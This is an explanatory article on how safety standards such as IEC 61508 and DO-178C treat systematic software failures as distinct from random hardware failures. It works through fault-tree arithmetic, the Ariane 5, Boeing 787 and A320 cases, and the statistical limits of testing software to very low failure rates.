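# How safety standards handle systematic failures without assigning probabilities

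## Random failures, systematic failures and numeric safety targets

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electrical and electronic systems working correctly. Examples of such systems are a sensor that shuts a valve before a tank bursts and the computer that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. Engineers and regulators use safety standards to decide whether a system like this is dependable enough to put into service. Under most standards, engineers calculate how often parts that wear out will fail and compare the result with a numeric limit. For design mistakes, which include every fault in software, they usually show that the developers worked with a required degree of rigour, without calculating a failure rate.

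IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Its current edition dates from 2010, and the next is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Process plants and machinery makers use the standard directly, and committees in other industries build their own standards on it. ISO 26262 is the equivalent for road vehicles. Developers of civil aircraft software follow DO-178C, guidance from the American aviation body RTCA.

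### Faults and failures

A failure is the event in which an item stops being able to do what its users require. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. A valve that closes in 16 seconds has failed.

A fault is the defect that causes a failure, and it can exist in a system for years beforehand. If an installer leaves the protective cover on a gas detector, the detector has a fault from that day on, but it fails only when gas arrives and no alarm sounds. Some engineers instead use "fault" for the broken state that follows a failure. IEC 61508 uses it for the cause, which is more useful for software, where the defect is there before anything goes wrong.

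Random hardware failures come from physical degradation. A pump bearing, for example, wears until it seizes. Nobody can predict when a particular bearing will fail, but a company that runs a thousand of them knows roughly how many will fail this year. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's definitions, explains that components degrade through many mechanisms at different speeds, and small differences in manufacture spread the failures out further, so equipment with many components fails at a predictable rate but at unpredictable times.

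A systematic failure results from a human mistake in specification, design, manufacture or operation. If a programmer enters the wrong temperature limit for a boiler controller, every controller produced has the same wrong limit, and replacing one with a new one doesn't fix the problem. The current IEC 61508 definition, reproduced in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) entry, ties such a failure deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or similar factors. An engineer can also reproduce a systematic failure at will by recreating the conditions that trigger it, which isn't possible with a bearing that has not yet worn.

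A systematic failure needs both a mistake and a condition that triggers it. According to an ISO technical report quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, the failure occurs with a probability of 1 once the condition arises. Until then the system can appear to have no faults, and Lundteigen and Rausand warn that a system free of systematic faults under some conditions may still have them under others. They also acknowledge that if the triggering condition occurs at random, one can argue that the failure does too, though engineers disagree on this point.

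Software has no parts that wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Hardware can fail randomly or systematically; a valve fitted backwards, for example, is a systematic fault. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the failure rates manufacturers publish cover mainly random failures, while plant owners see both kinds mixed together in their maintenance records, and often see more failures than the manufacturers' figures suggest.

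### Failure rates and numeric targets

The basic quantity for hardware is the failure rate, usually written λ, which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. It tends to be high when equipment is new, level off for most of the equipment's life and rise again as the equipment wears out. Most calculations assume the level period, where λ is constant. The probability that an item fails within t hours is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small.

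*Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) shows a sample data sheet for an industrial position sensor. The sensor's rate of dangerous failures that its own diagnostics miss is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one every 54 years. This means that a plant with 54 of these sensors should expect about one such failure a year, not that each sensor lasts 54 years.

For equipment that spends most of its time waiting, the more useful figure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a function fails when it is needed. An idle sensor can break without anyone noticing and stay broken until the next test. If technicians test it every T hours, a failure falls on average halfway between two tests, so the sensor is broken for about λT/2 of its life. With one test a year, T is 8,760 hours and the result is 0.0092, close to the 0.0094 on Reeve's sheet. The sensor would fail on about one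 demand in a hundred, and testing twice as often would halve that rate.

A system that controls something continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, has no separate demands to count, so engineers use the number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 uses the on-demand measure for functions needed no more than about once a year and the hourly measure for the rest.

Numeric safety targets are stricter for failures that cause more harm. In its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a failure condition (an aircraft-level state with adverse effects) to be probable if it only slightly increases the pilots' workload. A failure condition that would kill several people must be so improbable that nobody expects it to occur during the entire service life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA puts this probability at about 10⁻⁹ per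 flight hour or less. IEC 61508 applies a similar idea to industrial systems through its four safety integrity levels. The FAA first attached probabilities to system failures in 1982, as aircraft systems became more complex and took on more safety-critical functions. It still treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement.

### Two channels and one program

Reeve's sensor misses a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour by a factor of about two thousand. The usual way to close a gap of that size is redundancy, which means having more than one unit that can do the same job. A fault tree shows how much redundancy helps. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top of a diagram and works down through the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to produce the event above them, and an OR gate joins events that can each produce it alone.

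Take a control system with two channels, either of which can do the work alone. Each fails in a given hour with probability 10⁻⁴. The event at the top is the loss of both in the same hour, and an AND gate connects it to the two channel failures, A and B. If the failures are independent, then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

One channel alone would fail about every 14 months. The pair would fail together about once in 11,000 years, if both channels are working at the start of each hour.

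That gain depends entirely on the two channels failing independently. In general, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which reduces to P(A) × P(B) only when A's failure makes B's failure no more likely. If both channels run the same faulty program and receive an input that triggers the fault, both make the same wrong calculation, so for this kind of failure P(B given A) is 1.

The fault tree then needs an OR gate at the top. Its inputs are the paired hardware failures and the program fault, which is enough on its own to take out both channels. If q is the probability that a triggering input arrives in a given hour, the probability of losing both channels becomes q + (1 − q) × 10⁻⁸. In the table, q is set to one in a million for illustration.

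| Identical channels | Hardware failures only | With a shared program fault, q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |

The second channel still helps against worn-out hardware, but it does nothing against the program fault, and adding more channels wouldn't help either. The total can never fall below q, which nobody knows in practice.

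In a common-cause failure, one event or set of events disables several channels together. Software is only one source. An overheating cabinet can destroy both computers inside it, and the same technician can miscalibrate two sensors. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it rejects any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

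The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, failed in this way. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its position and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other stood by to take over. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too big, so the processor shut down. This happened in the standby unit first. The active unit stopped for the same reason within the next 72-millisecond data cycle, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

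The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, which triggered a fault that had been harmless on Ariane 4. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Engineers had earlier identified seven variables that might overflow in this way, but they protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the other three could not get large enough to matter.

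The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board also blamed the instruction to shut down the processor after any error of this type. The board traced this rule to a culture in the programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down a unit is sensible if the error means that it has broken, because a working backup can take over. On this flight, the rule shut down two units that had nothing physically wrong with them. A ground test using simulated signals for Ariane 5's actual trajectory would have exposed the problem.

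Running different programs on the two units might have saved the rocket, since a second team could have handled the conversion differently. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so both teams would have lacked the same information.

### Two kinds of requirement

Neither probability calculations nor duplicate components deal with design mistakes, so the standards contain two kinds of requirement. The kind for random hardware failures is a numeric limit. A function that closes a valve when pressure rises needs a sensor, a logic unit and the valve itself, and the designer adds up their probabilities of failure on demand. If the whole function may fail on one demand in a hundred, Reeve's sensor, at 0.0094, takes up 94% of the limit and leaves 0.0006 for the logic unit and valve.

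For systematic failures, the standards require a level of rigour. Developers must write down the requirements, review the design, test it in certain ways and have independent people check the work, and they must do more of this when the possible harm is worse. Both kinds of requirement appear on Reeve's data sheet. Next to the failure rates is the entry "SC 2", which has no rate attached. It is a grade on a four-step scale of confidence in how well the makers have guarded against systematic failures.

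The IEC separates systematic from random failures because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict, so statistics cannot describe them accurately. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, keeps this view and states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows a manufacturer to claim that a safety function meets its numeric target if the manufacturer has met all the requirements. The target therefore applies to the whole function, including software, although the calculation behind it covers only the hardware. According to the committee revising the standard, the requirements for dealing with systematic faults are based on industrial experience and judgement. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chip maker Texas Instruments,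 states that both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 exclude systematic failures from the hardware figures.

The FAA observes that engineers can find design errors in a simple aircraft system by testing it exhaustively. A complex system has too many possible states for that, so the agency instead accepts "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The rigour required depends on how bad the effects of a malfunction could be. The agency also does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability that a pilot or a mechanic will make an error.

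A function earns its safety rating only if its hardware figures and its development process both reach the level the rating requires. In *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand compare the two kinds of requirement to links in a chain, because a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on the other.

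## Whether a fixed software fault has a probability of failure

An engineer who says that software failures have no probability may mean any of three things: that the concept makes no sense for something that cannot wear out, that the probability exists but is too low to measure, or that it has a value but doesn't belong in a calculation with hardware failure rates. A standard can omit these probabilities for any of the three reasons, but evidence for one reason often doesn't support the others.

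### Three grounds for refusing a number

According to Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), mechanical engineers who ask for the reliability of a software component are told that it is "either a '1' or a '0'", which rarely satisfies them. The answer means that a program is either correct or faulty, and stays that way until someone changes it. The blog Entropic Thoughts makes the same point about design errors in general, noting that an accident may reveal a flaw that was already there. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how likely a faulty program is to fail, because the fault is already present. A column in Communications of the ACM also states that probabilistic approaches "do not apply" to software, partly because software links components in ways that break the independence assumptions behind the calculations.

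Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who wrote *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), also rejects reliability figures as evidence that software is safe. In a 2020 article in Communications of the ACM, she argues that reliability and safety are different properties. An accident can happen even when every component works perfectly, usually because of how the components interact. Her example is a gun, which works as reliably in a crowd as in a deserted area but is less safe to fire there. She objects to using the reliability figure as a measure of safety, so her objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the figure.

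The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini hold that the probability exists but that nobody can confirm it at the levels aircraft need. In a 1993 paper quoted by Daniels and Tudor, they argued that a team could build software with an extremely low failure probability but not know it had done so until the software had been used a great deal. They did not expect better statistics to solve this, because someone would still have to observe a very large amount of failure-free operation. They noted that civil aviation avoids the problem by judging software on other grounds, which in their view "falls far short of providing the assurance needed".

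In aviation, DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level of rigour does not imply a failure rate, so safety assessors can't use the levels as they use hardware rates. It also deliberately omits guidance on methods that predict software reliability from development data, because the methods available at the time did not produce trustworthy results. Neither statement denies that software has a failure probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that, because of these limitations, aircraft developers allocate numeric limits only to hardware.

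The position of IEC 61508 is less clear. The draft of its next edition states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but the current edition, as Daniels and Tudor point out, recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at the highest safety integrity level. Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher in Bielefeld, wrote in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Olwen (2020) that the standard deliberately omits these probabilities and that the choice is controversial. Some writers object to such probabilities on several grounds. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, calls it "technically infeasible" to measure the safety of software through random failures, and adds that trying to do so would not help engineers find the design problems that cause the failures.

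### From inputs to a probability

The case against calling the probability meaningless has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Given the same input, a program always produces the same output.
2. Each output is either right or wrong, so the set of inputs on which the program fails is fixed.
3. In service, each input arrives with some long-run frequency.
4. The program therefore fails with a long-run frequency equal to the combined frequency of the inputs on which it fails.

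As a formula, where f(x) is the program's output for input x:

P(failure) = Σₓ 1[f(x) is wrong] × Pr(x)

The indicator 1[f(x) is wrong] equals 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. Pr(x) is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system receives in use. Pai defines the failure probability of a trained neural network this way, but the formula works for any program that doesn't change while in use.

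The opening premise holds only if "input" covers everything that affects the output, including values the program stored earlier, the date, and the order in which two parts of the program reach a shared variable. Khlaaf gives a collision over a shared variable as an example of a systematic failure. Such a failure can look random to a user, but it recurs whenever the timing is the same.

The randomness comes entirely from the inputs. In a 2016 paper quoted by Daniels and Tudor, Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software fails systematically but argue that its failures are still random for the purposes of calculation, because nobody knows when an input that triggers one will arrive. Dice also obey the laws of mechanics but have probabilities that a casino can rely on.

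Suppose, for example, that a lift (elevator) must not move with a load of 800 kg or more, but the programmer of its controller wrote "more than 800 kg". The program is then wrong only at exactly 800 kg. To simplify the calculation, suppose also that only five loads ever occur. The last two columns show invented operational profiles for two buildings.

| Load | Correct action | Program's action | 1[wrong] | Share of trips, apartment block | Share of trips, office tower |
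|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | Move | Move | 0 | 0.700 | 0.20 |
| 400 kg | Move | Move | 0 | 0.240 | 0.30 |
| 600 kg | Move | Move | 0 | 0.050 | 0.30 |
| 800 kg | Refuse | Move | 1 | 0.009 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 kg | Refuse | Refuse | 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Only the 800 kg row contributes to the sum. The probability of failure per trip is 0.009 in the apartment block and 0.15 in the office tower, nearly 17 times higher, although the code is the same. In a building where nobody ever loads exactly 800 kg, the probability is zero. The overflow that later destroyed Ariane 5 likewise had zero probability of occurring on Ariane 4.

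Which lift performs worse also depends on the measure. The lift's safety function is to refuse overloads, so its probability of failure on demand counts only trips of 800 kg or more. In the apartment block, overloads make up 0.010 of all trips and the program's failures make up 0.009, so it fails on 90% of demands. In the office tower, the shares are 0.20 and 0.15, so it fails on 75%. The office lift is therefore much worse per trip but somewhat better per demand.

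The probability of failure is 1 or 0 for each row of the table, but the program as a whole fails on some share of trips, which an inspector could count. The unknown q in the earlier two-channel calculation is the same kind of sum, taken over the inputs that arrive in an hour.

### Unknown inputs, changing inputs and flawed requirements

In practice, the operational profile is rarely known in enough detail. The lift's owner could soon learn how often people travel with 200 kg, but would need far more records to estimate the share of trips at exactly 800 kg, which is the only share that affects the answer. Faults that survive testing tend to have rare triggers, so the sum depends most on the part of the profile with the least data. Daniels and Tudor add that it is very hard to list everything a program depends on in its surroundings. Olwen argues that talk of software reliability is meaningless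 without rigorous models of where the inputs come from and where the outputs go. This is a weaker claim than saying that no probability exists, because it only makes the probability conditional on a model of the inputs.

Profiles also change, as in Daniels and Tudor's example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. Their other example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on every run. It works 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero.

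Daniels and Tudor use these cases to attack the assumption, common in software reliability models, that each run has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. Their objection is strong against estimating reliability from past runs but weaker against the formula, because x can include the date and the value in the counter. The failing inputs are then easy to identify, but a test can run for years without reaching one. They accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no memory. They conclude that models relying on it cannot in general demonstrate very high reliability, and in this they agree with Littlewood and Strigini.

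The premise that each output is right or wrong is easier to dispute, because someone has to define "wrong". Developers usually compare the output with the written requirements, but the requirements can themselves be wrong. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software delayed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which help an aircraft stop. A requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor call this a contributing factor and note that the software did what its requirements specified. They say the same of the system that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft after a sensor failed, in the accidents of 2018 and 2019.

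If "wrong" means "different from the requirements", the indicator is 0 for the Warsaw landing, and a program can contribute to a crash while having a failure probability of zero. If "wrong" means "dangerous", the indicator is 1, but engineers would have needed to recognise the danger beforehand. Leveson's objection is strongest here, since according to Daniels and Tudor she considers flawed requirements the usual cause of software-related accidents. The formula still gives a definite answer once people agree on which outputs are dangerous, but it can't help them reach that agreement.

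### Adding the number to hardware rates

Someone who accepts all of this can still refuse to add a software figure to the hardware ones. Suppose that the hardware in two redundant channels fails at the same time with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, and that engineers can only estimate that the shared program's failure probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The total then lies between 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and about 10⁻⁵, a roughly 900-fold range. The hardware measurement barely affects the upper end, and a single total would hide this uncertainty.

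A hardware failure rate also applies more easily from one installation to another. Sensors of the same type should wear out at similar rates in similar conditions, so a manufacturer can print the rate on a data sheet. The lift program has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the building.

The argument for including a number for software is that leaving it out has the same effect on the arithmetic as setting it to zero. Daniels and Tudor report that some reliability engineers consider software a component like any other, which must therefore contribute to the system's failure rate. Daniels and Tudor reject the comparison with hardware, but the engineers are right that software contributes to the total. A fault tree with no entry for software gives the probability of losing the system through hardware alone, which a reader could easily mistake for the probability of losing it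 from any cause.

### The Boeing 787's 248-day counter

The Boeing 787 had a software fault with an unusually simple trigger. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2015), a counter in the software of each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then went into failsafe mode. If the aircraft's four main units were switched on at the same time and left on, they would all go into failsafe mode 248 days later, whatever the aircraft was doing, and it would lose all its alternating-current power. The FAA warned that the pilots could then lose control. Boeing had found the problem in laboratory testing.

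The FAA did not specify the counter's size or how fast it ran, but the figure fits a common design. A signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, so a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one every hundredth of a second overflows after 2³¹ hundredths of a second:

2³¹ ÷ 100 ≈ 21,474,836 seconds

21,474,836 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 248.55 days

In the formula, x is the time since someone last switched the units on. The indicator is 0 until x reaches 248.55 days and 1 from then on. Pr(x) is the probability that an airline leaves an aircraft powered for that long, which depends on its maintenance habits. The FAA first dealt with Pr(x) by ordering airlines to cut the power at least every 120 days, so that the counter would never reach 248.55 days. This left the faulty program in place. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software,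 which dealt with the fault itself.

No constant failure rate could describe this fault. If 1,000 aircraft had each run for 200 days without a break, they would have built up 4.8 million hours with no overflow. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would have taken this as strong evidence of reliability, but every aircraft would have lost its generators seven weeks later if left switched on. Daniels and Tudor make the general point that running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that any of them will run for two hours.

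### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a pilot command while cruising in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident records. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switchover between the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which help control pitch and roll.

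Four weeks later Airbus told airlines to remove L104, a version of these computers' software. Airbus' *ATA 27* (2025), the alert sent to operators, reported that one type of computer running L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. Earlier software for that type of computer did not have this weakness, so the remedy was to return to the previous version, L103+. The *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) from EASA, the European regulator, required the change before an affected aircraft's next flight, though it called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected.

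High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. The Sun may not have been responsible in this case. Researchers at the University of Surrey stated in a press release, quoted by Astronomy, that radiation on the day was normal for the altitude. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, told the magazine that cosmic rays from outside the solar system can occasionally have the same effect. The US investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*

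A software version can change what happens after particles hit a chip, though not how many hit it. Daniels worked on landing gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of all critical data, so it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He suspects that L104 introduced a new function without enough protection of this kind, and that the other computers did not cross-check it. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested that L104 might act in certain states that L103+ ignored, and that a corrupted value could look like one of those states. He also wondered whether the two versions ran on different hardware. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because under Airbus' instructions mechanics could load L103+ into the existing computers on many aircraft.

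If Daniels is right, the failure has a random part and a fixed part. Let r be the probability, in a given hour, that a particle corrupts data that L104 left unprotected. Then:

P(upset per hour) = r × 1[the software acts on the corrupted data]

The indicator is 1 for L104 and 0 for L103+. The trigger is a random hardware event, but the failure is also systematic by the IEC's definition, because a change to the design removes it. Neither "random" nor "software error" is a sufficient description alone, because the software fault explains the recall and the random trigger explains why most flights with L104 were uneventful.

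Engineers can estimate how often particles flip bits at cruising altitude, so this part of the operational profile is better understood than most. But Airbus did not know that L104 would act on the corrupted data. If it had, it could have corrected the program before release, and nobody would have needed the probability. Once engineers know enough about a software fault to put it into the formula, they usually know enough to remove it. A finished program's remaining probability of failure comes mainly from faults that nobody has found, and engineers can estimate it only by watching how the program performs.

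In 2008 a Qantas airliner pitched down violently after one of its three air data units sent out false readings, possibly because radiation had flipped a bit. *Astronomy*, citing an Australian government report, describes this as the only such incident in more than 28 million flight hours with that software, which gives a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. An estimate based on a single event could easily be several times too high or too low.

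## Why testing cannot confirm very low software failure rates

Few programs ever accumulate 28 million flight hours, but even that is too few to confirm that software meets the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the Qantas airliner's software had run for all those hours without failing, engineers could have concluded only that its failure rate was probably below about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit.

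Two papers from 1993 made this shortfall the central argument against numeric claims for critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated for NASA how long the necessary tests would take. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini examined other evidence that might make up the difference and concluded that it would not be enough.

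*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reconstructs the rough fleet calculation behind the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet must be no more than about one, each condition can occur at most once in 10⁹ hours. Fleets have grown since then, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated that with 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, so they did not consider the limit too strict.

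### How long a failure-free test must be

Butler and Finelli also treat software failures as random because the inputs are random. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs and receives K inputs an hour, its failure rate λ is Kp. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is very nearly e^(−λn), the same formula engineers use for hardware with a constant failure rate.

Suppose that a program has just completed n hours of testing without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, engineers look for the λ at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

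e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a program runs for n hours of testing without failing, engineers state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/n per hour, because a program with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. The rule also works for functions that act on demand, with n as the number of demands.

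To confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one machine. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate those hours. Confirming a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ takes only 30,000 failure-free demands, or about three weeks of continuous testing at one demand a minute.

These figures assume that the program doesn't fail during the test. If it fails once and the engineers leave the fault in place, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, so they need some 47,000 demands to confirm 10⁻⁴. If they fix the fault, they have a different program, and Daniels and Tudor insist that the count must restart from zero unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

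Butler and Finelli's own example uses a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

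### Starting from near ignorance

A 95% confidence level describes how reliably a test catches bad programs, but it doesn't directly give the probability that a particular program is good. To get that probability, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor first states how plausible each possible failure rate seems and then revises those beliefs using the test results.

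To represent an assessor who knows almost nothing, they gave every possible value of λ equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's beliefs about λ follow the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all these values gives:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of running without failure is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight is 10/1,010, or about 1%. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the assessor must first see 10⁹ hours without a failure.

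Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, because assessors usually know something about how a program was built. They therefore considered an assessor who already has beliefs about the program and wants a 50% chance that it will survive a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. In their example, an assessor who reaches 50% after a test without failures must have started at 46%. The test adds only four percentage points, so the assessor has to justify the initial 46% in some other way.

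### Finding and fixing faults

Testers usually fix each fault they find and continue testing, and the times between failures tend to grow. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to these times and extends it to predict how the program will behave after the latest fix. The model could save a lot of testing if the curve stayed accurate far beyond the data.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix reduced the failure probability about fourfold. To meet their target, a flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 fixes.

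But testers can't fix the 23rd fault until they find it, and by then it would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so it would take about 340,000 years to appear. The slowest of the other programs would take nearly 700,000 years. These figures also assume that the curve remains accurate at failure rates billions of times lower than any the experimenters observed.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to failure that testers could claim. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

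A fix can also introduce a new fault. Most growth models assume that fixes work, or average out the effect of occasional bad ones, but a single bad fix could reduce a safety-critical program's reliability by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long test. They still consider growth models accurate for many programs with modest reliability targets, provided that the test inputs match those the program receives in use.

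### Faster tests

Engineers can shorten the wait by running tests faster than real time, but this helps most with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time needed to meet their target at different input rates, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing. One that receives an input every hour would need 32 years, and a flight control system that handles ten a second would need over a million years. Butler and Finelli add that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, so these figures are optimistic.

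Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second comes to about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ inputs. If a simulated flight computer processed each one in a millisecond, 10,000 parallel simulations would finish in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. If a team has a 5% doubt about whether its checker would notice a wrong answer, it can't get far beyond 95% confidence from that checker, however many tests it runs.

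The simulated inputs must also match the operational profile, which engineers know least well for the rare inputs that matter most.

### Service history

Daniels and Tudor report pressure from industry to allow commercial and open-source programs into safety-critical systems on the strength of their record in use, because they have already run on real inputs. Some records are good, such as that of the American telephone switches Littlewood and Strigini mention, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But a record can confirm a system's reliability only after years of use, and regulators have to decide on a new aircraft before it carries passengers.

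A record also applies only to the same software, on the same hardware, with the same kinds of input. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the example of a program that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The program's normal function fails in this mode. The developer leaves maintenance sessions out of the records because they don't seem relevant to normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail repeatedly, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the record.

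In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. It had no need for location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided using any. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of service in places with good GPS reception would not have revealed the dependence.

Engineers sometimes rely instead on the developer's record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini used another simple formula to estimate how much confidence such a record can support. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that all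 the projects are equally difficult and that somebody has confirmed that the earlier products met their targets.

### Several versions of one program

N-version programming is a form of redundancy for software. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs together and uses the answer that most of them give. Unlike copies of one program, programs by different teams might not share every fault.

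Butler and Finelli show how much the failure rate of a system with redundant programs depends on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose that three programs each process one input per second and fail on one input in a million, and that the system fails when at least two of them fail on the same input. If the programs fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², per input, which is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If they don't, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

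*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. According to the blog post *reliability via n version programming* (2026), the experimenters generated a new random set of tests for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same fault from all of them.

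The experimenters then ran every program on the same million inputs. On average, the programs failed on 0.07% of them. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if they failed independently, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed this.

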